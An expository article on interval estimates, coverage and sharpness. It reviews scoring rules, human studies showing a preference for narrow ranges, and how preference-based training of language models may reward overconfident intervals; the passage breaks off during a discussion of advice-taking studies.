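# Feedback timing and the human preference for sharp estimates over honest coverage

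## Interval estimates, coverage and how ratings train a language model

An interval estimate answers a question with a range instead of a single figure. Engineers, economists, weather services and language models all use such ranges when they do not know the exact value. Suppose a manager asks how long a software task will take, and one programmer answers "140 to 150 hours" and another "80 to 240 hours". The manager sees at once that the first range is narrower and much easier to schedule around, but nobody can tell whether either range contains the true figure until the task is finished. The manager would have to wait for many finished tasks to learn whether a programmer's ranges can be trusted in general.

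This difference in timing may lead people to reward answers that are too narrow. If it does, language models could learn to give such answers, because developers train them partly on human ratings.

### What a listener can check, and when

Forecasters often give an interval a nominal level, such as 90%, which is the share of such intervals they say will contain the true value. Coverage, also called the hit rate, is the share that actually contain it. Sharpness is how narrow an interval is, whether or not it contains the true value. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency over many cases.

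In the following invented example, a programmer gives 90% intervals for ten tasks and the team later records the hours.

| Task | 90% interval (hours) | Actual hours | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 to 40 | 36 | yes |
| 2 | 10 to 14 | 13 | yes |
| 3 | 60 to 75 | 110 | no |
| 4 | 20 to 26 | 22 | yes |
| 5 | 140 to 150 | 171 | no |
| 6 | 8 to 12 | 9 | yes |
| 7 | 45 to 55 | 52 | yes |
| 8 | 90 to 105 | 84 | no |
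| 9 | 15 to 20 | 31 | no |
| 10 | 24 to 30 | 29 | yes |

Six of the ten intervals contain the recorded figure, so coverage is 60%, 30 points below the nominal level, and the programmer is overconfident. A manager who stopped checking after task 2 would have found nothing wrong. A single hit hardly distinguishes a forecaster who covers 90% of the time from one who covers 60%, because the first is only one and a half times as likely to produce it. Ten cases provide stronger evidence. If the tasks are independent, a calibrated forecaster would cover six or fewer of them only about 1.3% of the time. In a real project, one delay often affects several tasks, so the manager needs more cases than this calculation suggests.

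Real estimates can look much like the invented ones. *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019) analysed the judgments of 28 Norwegian software professionals on the same thirty maintenance tasks, which a telecom company had already completed. Half of them gave 90% intervals in the usual way, and these covered the actual effort about 66% of the time. Their average width was 1.12 times their midpoint (for "80 to 240 hours" the ratio is 1). The other half started with a fixed range, from half to double their most likely figure, and stated the probability that it contained the actual effort. Jørgensen converted these answers into 90% intervals, which covered the actual effort about 88% of the time but were wider, at 1.38 times the midpoint.

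One participant gave ranges only 0.20 times as wide as their midpoint, roughly "130 to 160 hours", and they contained the true value about 10% of the time. Yet this person's single best guesses beat the group's average, with a mean absolute error of 4.11 against 4.96, so a listener would have been right to admire the guesses but not the ranges.

Jørgensen's participants learned the actual effort right after each task, yet the group using the usual method still fell 24 points short over the thirty tasks. Prompt feedback was evidently not enough to calibrate them, although the overall average doesn't show whether their ranges improved along the way.

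### Sharp, subject to being calibrated

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set out what is now the accepted aim of forecasting, which is to be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. They define sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, and calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that follow. Anyone can therefore measure sharpness as soon as the forecast arrives, but must wait for the outcomes to measure calibration.

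Neither width nor coverage is enough alone. If only width mattered, the best answer to the manager would be a range one second long. "Between zero and infinity" would be best if only coverage mattered, because it always contains the truth. Requiring exactly 90% coverage does not help either, since a forecaster could say "zero to infinity" for nine tasks and give a range that is certain to miss for the tenth. Jørgensen describes a more realistic case, in which 90% of past projects of some type took less than 1,000 hours and an estimator quotes 1,000 hours as the 90% upper limit for every new one. The estimator will be calibrated but will have told the client nothing about the project at hand.

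Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting. In each round they drew a current state of the weather at random and then an outcome that varied around it. The "ideal" forecaster knew the current state. The "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run pattern and issued the same forecast every time. Their 90% intervals covered the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time, so the two were about equal by coverage alone, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

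The same happened with real forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. Over 5,136 forecasts, the 90% intervals from three statistical methods covered 89.2%, 90.4% and 88.4% of outcomes, with average widths of 7.51, 6.55 and 5.31 metres per second. The sharpest method's intervals were about a fifth narrower than those of the method with the highest coverage, and their coverage was about two percentage points lower.

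Statisticians can also combine the two qualities in one number with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they actually believe. One example is the interval score, which adds a penalty for each miss to the interval's width. Jørgensen also requires an estimator's ranges to be wider where the actual uncertainty is greater. The professionals mostly failed to meet this requirement, as the average correlation between the relative width of their ranges and the size of their errors was slightly negative in both groups.

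### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that raters prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

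For the software question, the language model would write two answers, say "140 to 150 hours" and "80 to 240 hours". A rater reads both and picks one. In some interfaces, raters also mark how strong their preference is on a scale of five or eight points, but developers often reduce this rating to a plain choice before training.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which returns a single number, the score r, for a question and an answer. Developers connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

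$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here x is the question, A ≻ B means that the rater picks answer A over answer B, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. If 60% of raters pick the narrow range, its fitted lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

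In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as the expected score minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. The exact solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

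where π_ref(y | x) is the probability of answer y under the starting model and π(y | x) is its probability after training.

When β is small, the trained model can give the narrow range much more often than raters prefer it. Suppose the starting model gives only the two answers above, each half the time, and 60% of raters pick the narrow one. With β = 1, the trained model gives the narrow range 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model gives the narrow range about 98% of the time. Actual training only approximates this solution, and a real model has far more than two possible answers, but the direction of the effect is the same. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, fits the language model to the same choices without a separate reward model, so it has the same problem.

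The rater chooses between the two answers before anyone has done the task. This is an immediate rating, meaning one made before the rater knows the truth or the consequences. The rater does not know how many hours the task will take, or how often the model's other ranges have contained the truth. A single pair of answers could not reveal coverage, because coverage is a property of a set of intervals. A diligent rater could look up a settled fact, such as the length of a river, but could not look up the outcome of a forecast.

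Lambert observes that the chosen answer is often not the correct one, only better than the alternative on the screen. In the standard setup, one question and one answer form a complete episode, so the number of hours the task finally took never affects training. The rater also does not know whether the answer will help somebody decide well, which is a different target from preference. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write explanations that help people spot AI-written text. People were right over 8 percentage points more often when the training aimed at correct decisions than when it used RLHF.

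Human ratings now shape models less directly than this outline suggests. Newer training recipes, according to Lambert, add long stages of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and AI systems now supply part of the preference data. People outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

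A reward model's preferences can also differ from those of the people whose choices it should predict. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. Reward models favoured the vague answers much more often than people did. Vagueness in that experiment meant many unspecific claims, not a wide numerical range, so the result does not transfer directly to interval estimates, but it is a reason not to assume that preference training always rewards the more specific answer.

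### Range, tone and hedge

An answer can seem confident because it gives a narrow range, has a confident tone, or lacks a hedge, which is a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I'm not sure, but". Much of the evidence on confidence mixes these features, although they can occur in any combination. A programmer who says "80 to 240 hours, no question about it" gives a wide range in a confident tone. One who says "I'm not sure, but maybe 140 to 150 hours" hedges a narrow range. A plain "140 to 150 hours" gives the same narrow range with no hedge and no special show of confidence. Coverage applies only to the range, because it measures how often outcomes fall inside the ranges given.

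*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When choosing directly between two advisers, they more often took the one whose advice was uncertain. This is strong evidence against a general dislike of ranges, but it doesn't settle whether people who compare two ranges tend to prefer the narrower one.

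Ordinary rating data rarely allow such a clean separation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a pair of answers from PRISM, a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model gave only a name, Jacob Zuma, which was out of date. The other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The rater preferred the hedged answer, but it was also correct and longer, so we can't tell from this choice what the rater thought of the hedge.

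Testing whether people prefer sharp estimates thus requires comparing ranges that differ only in width. Even if people do prefer them, timing may not be the cause, because people might favour narrow answers even after learning the truth. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued in the 1990s that timing does play a part. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the answers fixed and change when people judge them. Whether language models acquire the preference depends on how the width and coverage of their ranges change when developers train them on ratings.

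## Theory: why a late and partial penalty for misses narrows intervals

Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue in a few sentences of *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that listeners can reward a forecaster for being informative as soon as they hear the estimate, but can reward accuracy only later, when feedback arrives. A forecaster who wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to give narrow ranges.

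Yaniv and Foster present the timing of feedback as an additional pressure to give narrow intervals. They attribute the main pressure to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational norm that speakers should be informative as well as truthful. A forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% is likely to be right, but few listeners will find it useful. None of the three studies in the paper varied when feedback arrived, so their timing argument was a conjecture.

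### Error measured against width

Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, describe two people who arrive at a meeting at 5:15. John had promised to be there at 5:00 and Bill at "fivish". John seems later than Bill because he committed to a more exact time.

They express this intuition in a measure of accuracy called the normalized error, (t − m)/g, where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. A range contains the truth exactly when its normalized error lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The United Nations had 159 members in 1987, so the estimate "120 to 140" has a normalized error of 1.45, and "130 to 132" has one of 14, although its midpoint is slightly closer to the truth.

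Forecasters can always reduce their normalized error by widening the range, so the model also needs a cost that rises with width. Yaniv and Foster give the detailed definitions in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$L = \frac{|t-m|}{g} + \lambda \ln g$$

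where a lower L means a better estimate and λ is the weight that the listener puts on narrowness. Because of the logarithm, doubling the width always costs the same amount, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200.

Forecasters don't know t, but they may know how far off their midpoints are on average. The width that minimizes the expected value of L is that average error divided by λ. This width doesn't depend on the nominal level, so a forecaster who aims to please such a listener would give the same range for a 50% interval as for a 99% interval.

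Quillien and colleagues estimated λ at 0.49 from the choices of 98 people. If the forecaster's belief is normally distributed and calibrated, the best range for a listener with that λ is about 1.63 standard deviations wide and contains the truth about 58% of the time. The participants knew the correct answers when they chose, so late feedback cannot explain their preference for narrow ranges. Even without a delay, a listener like them would reward ranges with coverage far below 90%.

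People give ranges about as narrow as this model implies, or narrower. Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked three groups of students the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and marked their answers on scales of varying fineness. The second gave 95% confidence intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a "plus or minus". Their ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively.

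Asking for 95% intervals did not produce significantly wider ranges than the other methods. Even the best-calibrated student in the group asked for them would have had to widen every range fivefold to reach 95% coverage, and the median student seventeenfold. For example, a fivefold widening would turn a guess of "200 to 260 million" for the US population into "80 to 380 million", and a seventeenfold widening would put the lower bound below zero.

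Students in the first group still chose coarser scales when they knew less, and their coverage stayed between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest, which always included the truth. Among those who gave 95% intervals, range width and error size had an average correlation of 0.76 after a logarithmic transformation. Part of that correlation must come from the mix of quantities, since anyone's ranges and errors will be larger for the height of a mountain in feet than for a date in years. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading such a range as a prediction of the size of the error rather than as a set of values that almost certainly includes the truth.

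### A fixed price for missing

The interval score makes the nominal level matter. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where d is the distance from y to the nearer bound, or zero if the interval contains y. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each hour by which the range misses costs as much as 20 hours of width.

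For the programmer's fifth task in the invented table, the 90% interval was 140 to 150 hours and the work took 171, so the score is 10 + 20 × 21 = 430. A range of 80 to 240 hours would have scored 160. If the task had taken 147 hours, the narrow range would have scored 10 and the wide one still 160. The narrow range does better whenever the outcome falls inside it or less than 7.5 hours outside. Over all ten tasks, the penalties for misses add up to 1,460 points and the widths to 85, but the manager could see only the widths on the day of the estimates.

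A forecaster who wants the best expected score should report an honest 90% interval. Moving the upper bound out by one minute always adds a minute to the width, but it saves 20 minutes of penalty if the outcome lies above the new bound. The move improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 20. The forecaster should therefore stop when 5% of the probability lies above the interval and, by the same reasoning, when 5% lies below it. At any nominal level 1 − α, the best interval leaves α/2 of the probability in each tail.

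The score depends on the units of measurement, which is a problem when a quantity could span several orders of magnitude. For a range of "one million to one billion", raising the lower bound to 50 million barely changes the width, although it rules out a fifty-fold range of values. The online post *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* proposes measuring both the width and the miss on a logarithmic scale. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to test language models on rough estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers were powers of ten, and the models' intervals were scored on the exponents.

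### When part of the penalty never arrives

We can use the interval score to calculate how much a delay would narrow a range, which Yaniv and Foster did not do. Suppose that a listener penalizes the forecaster for width immediately and in full, but that only a fraction δ of the penalty for misses ever takes effect. The manager might check one estimate in five, which would make δ equal to 0.2 on average. Or the manager might check them all but care less about a miss discovered a year later.

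Moving the upper bound out by a minute still costs a minute of width, but the expected saving is now only δ times as large. The forecaster should stop widening earlier, when the probability in each tail is

$$P(y<l) = P(y>u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\delta}$$

The best coverage therefore falls from 1 − α to 1 − α/δ. The table below gives the results for a nominal 90% interval when the forecaster's belief is a normal distribution.

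| Share of the penalty that arrives (δ) | Probability in each tail | Coverage | Width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 3.29 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 2.56 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 67% | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 50% | 1.35 |
| 0.1 or less | 50% | none | 0 |

Coverage falls faster as δ gets smaller. Cutting δ from 1 to 0.5 lowers coverage by 10 percentage points, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers coverage by another 30. At 0.1 the range shrinks to a single point, the forecaster's median. The forecaster has the same calibrated belief in every row, and only the reported range changes. Someone who saw only the ranges might easily conclude that the forecaster was overconfident.

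The formula also implies that a partial penalty should do much less harm to a 99% interval than to a 90% interval, because the penalty per unit of miss is ten times as large for the 99% interval. With δ at 0.2, coverage falls from 90% to 50% for the 90% interval but only from 99% to 95% for the 99% interval. Observers can check this difference.

The language models that Epstein and colleagues tested did not follow this pattern. Intervals from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, covered 63% of the answers at a nominal level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If the model had calibrated beliefs and was responding only to a partial penalty, δ would have to be 0.27, 0.12 and 0.03 respectively, so no single discount fits all three levels. Yaniv and Foster's trade-off model fits flat coverage better because it does not depend on the nominal level.

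That model can also account for timing. If only a fraction δ of the normalized error counts, the best width is δ times its previous value. With the λ that Quillien and colleagues estimated, a listener who applies half the error term would elicit ranges with about 32% coverage instead of 58%. Both models imply that a weaker penalty narrows the range, but by different amounts, and in the trade-off model the range never shrinks to a point.

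### Why one outcome reveals little about coverage

Even a listener who learned every outcome immediately would have trouble judging a forecaster's coverage. A forecaster's 90% intervals might contain the outcome only 65% of the time. That is close to the 66% that Jørgensen found for software professionals using the usual method, and Epstein and colleagues found an average of about 65% for nominal 99% intervals across several models.

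A hit is 0.72 times as likely from this forecaster as from a calibrated one (0.65/0.90), and a miss is 3.5 times as likely (0.35/0.10). A listener who initially considers the two kinds of forecaster equally likely should put the chance of a faulty one at 42% after one hit and 78% after one miss, so a miss is much more informative than a hit. But dismissing everyone who misses once would be a poor policy, because a calibrated forecaster has about a 65% chance of missing at least once in ten intervals.

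A better policy is to wait for more cases. A listener who collects thirteen intervals and raises an alarm at four or more misses will catch the faulty forecaster 72% of the time and wrongly accuse a calibrated one 3.4% of the time. With twenty-five intervals and an alarm at six or more misses, the listener will catch the faulty forecaster 92% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms. Smaller faults are harder to find. A forecaster whose 90% intervals cover 80% of outcomes, as in the row of the table where half the penalty arrives, would set off the thirteen-interval alarm only about a quarter of the time. All these figures assume independent outcomes.

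The lack of repeated cases is a separate problem from delay. A listener who judges one answer from each of hundreds of forecasters, and learns the truth immediately, still cannot work out any one forecaster's coverage. But a listener who pays forecasters by the full interval score on each outcome doesn't need to know their coverage. A single score depends heavily on luck, but the honest interval always has the best expected score. The lack of repeated cases therefore matters most when listeners reward a reputation for reliability or choose whom to consult next, and less when they pay according to a proper score.

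### What the listener and the forecaster must be like

Delay narrows ranges in these calculations only if it makes the listener penalize misses less. A manager who keeps records and eventually applies the full penalty gives the forecaster no reason to narrow the range. A listener who knows nothing about the subject can judge a range only by its width, but a knowledgeable one can also penalize a likely miss before the outcome is known. Someone who has run many software projects, for example, may find "140 to 150 hours" implausible and rate it lower. If that person's expectations are sound, an immediate rating can include nearly all of the penalty that the outcomes would have produced on average.

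The value of δ thus depends on the particular listeners, and only experiments can measure it. It may also vary by topic, because people know more about how long a car journey takes than about next year's inflation.

The calculations also assume that forecasters adjust their ranges to whatever earns a reward. People do seem to respond to penalties for misses. In *Overconfident for real?*, Krawczyk (2011) paid participants under a rule that makes the honest interval the most profitable, and they gave wider intervals as a result. In *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, Schlag and van der Weele (2015) also report good experimental results with a payment rule. Experts name the set of outcomes they consider more likely than any others, and their pay depends on how that set compares with the actual outcome. These experiments suggest that payment can change people's ranges, but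 people may respond less strongly to a listener's mild approval.

In a language model, the optimization step of preference training adjusts the width of intervals, whether or not the model wants to impress the rater. It is still uncertain how reward models score ranges of different widths, and whether the training contains enough numerical estimates to shape how wide the model makes its ranges.

Narrow ranges are weak evidence for the timing argument, because they have other possible causes. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues asked people to describe whole distributions of real-world quantities. The answers were about as concentrated as the real distributions, but they should have been more spread out, because people were also unsure where the real distributions lay. Participants knew they were unsure but did not know how to allow for it. Such an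 error would produce narrow ranges even if nobody rewarded them.

Epstein and colleagues propose a similar explanation for language models, which they call a perception tunnel. On each question, the model behaves as if one part of its probability distribution were the whole. If that part holds 65% of the probability, a nominal 99% interval will cover about 64% of outcomes, and raising the nominal level to 99.8% will barely increase coverage. This would explain why coverage stays flat as the nominal level rises, although their experiments did not observe the restriction directly.

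Quillien and colleagues offer another alternative, arguing that a narrow range communicates well because it summarizes everything the speaker believes about the quantity. In their model, listeners reconstruct a normal distribution around the midpoint, with a standard deviation proportional to the width of the range. The model matched people's choices best when the standard deviation was 0.74 times the width, although the trade-off model fitted the same choices slightly better. To convey the right distribution to such a listener, a speaker should give a range that extends 0.67 standard deviations either side of the midpoint, which contains the truth about half the time.

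This interval is 1.35 standard deviations wide, the same as in the table row where only a fifth of the penalty arrives. A forecaster who follows a convention of speech could therefore give the same ranges as one who exploits a forgetful listener, and measuring coverage would not distinguish them. An experimenter would have to change when the listener learns the truth, or the size of the penalty for a miss, and see whether the ranges change.

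### When a narrow guess is reasonable

In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue that people have good reason to give up some accuracy to be informative. In their example, Latif must choose between four law schools. Based on past applicants' choices, the probabilities are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess even though it is more likely to be wrong than right, while "one of those four" is certain to be true but uninformative.

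They give each guess an expected value of

$$E = P \cdot J^{\,Q}$$

where P is the probability that the guess is true, Q is the share of possible answers that it rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values being informative. A false guess earns nothing, however narrow it was. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its value is 0.38 × J^0.75. "Yale or Harvard" rules out two and has a value of 0.68 × J^0.5.

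When J is 1, only truth counts, and the best guess names all four schools. The best guess is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" when J is between 1.67 and 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" when it is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" when it is higher. A person with a J of 5 would therefore be rational to guess "Yale or Harvard", which has a 68% chance of being true. Dorst and Mandelkern don't think a person needs any particular J to be rational, since different people and situations call for different trade-offs.

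Their formula does not fully describe how people guess. Quillien and colleagues showed people boxes of coloured balls and asked them to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. When a box held five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of a fourth, people named one colour or three more often than two. Naming two would suggest that the second colour was more likely than the third, although they were equally common. The formula cannot produce this pattern, because if it ranks one colour above two, it must also rank two above three. The result is stronger evidence against the exact formula than against the general idea that an informative guess can be worth some risk of error.

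The same reasoning applies to a dinner guest asked when he will arrive. "About half past five" is more useful than a range wide enough to cover every possible delay, and the host knows it may be wrong. If nobody has asked for a particular level of confidence, a range that contains the truth half the time is not necessarily a failure.

A request for a 90% interval settles in advance how to trade width against misses. At that level, the interval score penalizes each hour by which the outcome falls outside the range 20 times as heavily as each hour of width. A programmer who thinks a narrower range would be more useful can say "140 to 150 hours, with about an even chance", which is informative and honest. Giving the same range as a 90% interval overstates how likely it is to be right.

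Dorst and Mandelkern leave room for this objection. They discuss a related error, in which people rank a detailed statement as more probable than a vaguer one that it implies. They attribute this to people judging the statements by how good they would be as guesses. They accept that this is sometimes a mistake, but consider it understandable because guessing is an ordinary part of thinking and talking. The students who gave Yaniv and Foster the same narrow ranges whether or not anyone had asked for 95% may have made a similar mistake.

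The harm from an overly narrow range depends on how the listener uses it. Someone who treats every range as a rough indication, whatever the label, will not be badly misled. But a manager might sign a fixed-price contract for 150 hours of work because 150 was the upper end of a programmer's 90% interval. The manager would expect the work to overrun about one time in twenty. If the programmer had really given a 50% range, it would overrun about one time in four.

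## Experiments on how people judge narrow and wide estimates

People may prefer narrow estimates for reasons unrelated to delayed feedback. To test this, researchers show people a narrow and a wide estimate of the same quantity, tell them the true value, and ask which estimate they prefer. If people still choose the narrow estimate after learning that it missed the true value, late feedback cannot be the reason.

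### Near misses against very wide ranges

Yaniv and Foster described an early version of this experiment in 1990. Participants imagined being a senator who asks two aides for quick estimates and later compares them with the truth. One question was how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. Aide A said $20 billion to $40 billion, aide B said $18 billion to $20 billion, and the correct figure was $22.5 billion. Participants said which aide they would rather consult in future.

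In 1995 Yaniv and Foster published three further studies, in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. The rankings fitted their trade-off model.

For one item in the third study, participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. Yaniv and Foster report that 90% preferred "140 to 150", although only "50 to 300" contained the correct answer. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) describes a second item with the same result. The air distance from Chicago to New York is 713 miles, and 90% of participants preferred "730 to 780" to "700 to 1,500".

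The estimates people chose often have better interval scores than the ones they rejected, even though these choices look like mistakes. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty that grows with the size of a miss, so lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for all three items at two nominal levels.

| Item and true value | Range | Score at 90% | Score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
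| UN members, 159 | 140 to 150 | 190 | 370 |
| | 50 to 300 | 250 | 250 |
| Air distance, 713 miles | 730 to 780 | 390 | 730 |
| | 700 to 1,500 | 800 | 800 |
| Education spending, $22.5 billion | 18 to 20 | 52 | 102 |
| | 20 to 40 | 20 | 20 |

For the UN item, the narrow range scores better than the wide one only at nominal levels below 92.5%. For the air distance, it scores better up to about 95.5%. Yaniv and Foster's examples give no nominal level, so participants had no fixed penalty for a miss, and preferring the narrow range was defensible. The 90% majorities therefore show that people will forgive a near miss, but not that they are wrong to do so.

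The wide ranges in these two items also had midpoints further from the true value. The middle of "700 to 1,500" is 1,100 miles, which is 387 miles too high, while the middle of "730 to 780" is only 42 miles too high. The second answer would be much more useful for planning a flight. Teigen and colleagues similarly call the rejected ranges misleading as well as wide.

They also recount an experiment by McKenzie and Amin (2002) in which the uninformative answer conveyed even less. One student predicted that the next person to enter a room would be over 6 feet 8 inches tall, another predicted someone under 6 feet 8, and the person turned out to be 6 feet 7. Most participants preferred the first prediction, although it was wrong, to the second, which was right but would have been right about almost anybody.

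The trade-off model sometimes favours the wide range. With the weight on narrowness that Quillien and colleagues estimated (λ = 0.49), the narrow range for the UN item scores 2.53 and the wide one 2.77. Lower scores are better, so the model predicts the narrow range, which the majority chose. For education spending, the wide range scores better, at 1.84 against 2.09, because the narrow range missed by more than its own width and the wide one was not absurdly wide. Yaniv and Foster reported that the model predicted the preferences in the study, but they did not report the choices on that item separately.

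### Software managers choosing between two developers

A fairer test would use wide ranges that a sensible forecaster might give, state the nominal confidence level, and show several outcomes. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) came close to this in the last of the four studies in *Better Sure than Safe?*. Their participants were 37 software professionals at a Norwegian company that built financial and e-commerce systems. All had some experience managing projects and had just received a short training in interval estimates and confidence levels.

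The professionals imagined managing two developers who had estimated the same five tasks. The developers gave the same best guesses, needed the same effort, and said they were 90% confident in their ranges, but one developer's ranges were wider. The participants saw the ranges and the actual effort side by side, as in the table below, which adds the interval scores at the 90% level.

| Task | Actual effort | Narrow range | Score | Wide range | Score |
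|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 1 to 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 to 12 | 64 | 2 to 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 0.5 to 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 to 2 | 41.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 to 15 | 7 | 5 to 30 | 25 |
| Total | | | 118.5 | | 79 |

The narrow ranges contained the actual effort in three of the five tasks, and in two of those three it fell exactly on the upper bound. The wide ranges contained it in four. When asked whose estimates they would prefer if they were the project manager, 35 of the 37 professionals chose the developer with the narrow ranges and two chose the developer with the wide ranges.

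The wide ranges have the better interval score, 79 to 118.5 (lower is better), so this time the majority preferred the ranges that scored worse. But the narrow ranges score better on three of the five tasks, and without task 2 they would win overall, by 54.5 to 61. Five tasks are also too few to show that someone is badly calibrated, because a developer whose 90% ranges contain the actual value 90% of the time will still hit three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time. A manager could reasonably prefer the narrow ranges, but this doesn't easily explain why nearly everyone did.

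The trade-off model does not explain such a lopsided vote either. With λ at 0.49 and errors measured from the developers' best guesses, the total penalty is 7.3 for the narrow ranges and 7.2 for the wide ones, almost a tie. The professionals either cared more about narrowness than Quillien's participants did or valued it for some other reason.

The professionals' other answers suggest that they took narrow ranges as a sign of skill. Twenty-nine said the developer with narrow ranges knew more about how to solve the tasks, and one chose the developer with wide ranges. When asked who knew more about the uncertainty of the effort, 11 chose the developer with narrow ranges and 17 chose the other. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the professionals treated knowledge of a task and knowledge of its uncertainty as different, perhaps even opposite. Knowledge of the task counted for more when they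 had to pick one developer.

Narrow ranges may be a sign of task knowledge. In another of the four studies, 20 professionals in five teams estimated one industrial project, and those who knew more about how to do the work gave narrower but less accurate ranges than colleagues who knew less. A manager who correctly takes a narrow range as a sign of technical skill could therefore still get a bad schedule.

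A second scenario kept the ranges the same and changed only the stated confidence. Both developers' ranges contained the actual effort in three of five tasks, but one had claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%, which matched the record exactly. Fifteen professionals preferred the overconfident developer and 14 the calibrated one, while the rest saw no difference or didn't know. When asked who knew more about the uncertainty, 23 chose the calibrated developer and only three the overconfident one. Of the 15 who preferred the overconfident developer, 11 said the other one understood the uncertainty better.

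The professionals tolerated an honest statement of low confidence much better than a wide range. The two scenarios used different numbers, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference between 35 to 2 and 15 to 14 is large. The result also fits Jørgensen's later finding that professionals are better calibrated when they attach a probability to a fixed range. Stating a low probability may feel less like admitting ignorance.

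In this study, as in Yaniv and Foster's, people knew the true values when they chose, so delayed feedback cannot be the whole cause of the preference for narrow ranges. It could still strengthen the preference. Jørgensen and colleagues expect that it does, because managers seldom see a table like the one above. Of the more than 100 projects the researchers examined at six organisations, about 30% had used ranges for individual activities, but only three had recorded the actual effort in a form that allowed a comparison. People used to such workplaces might also keep rewarding narrow ranges out of habit in an experiment, even when they know the outcomes.

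### Advice with and without a range

The strongest evidence against a general dislike of ranges comes from Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's 2018 paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* In their experiments, people disliked advisers who were "not sure" but not advisers who gave ranges. The experiments measured what people thought of the advice and the advisers, but not how closely they followed the advice.

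Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...*, measured whether people used advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted the results of basketball, baseball and American football games, the number of US deaths from COVID-19 by a set date, or the preferences of people in a survey. They first made their own prediction and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. In most studies they chose which of the two predictions to submit, and they earned more money the closer it was to the outcome.

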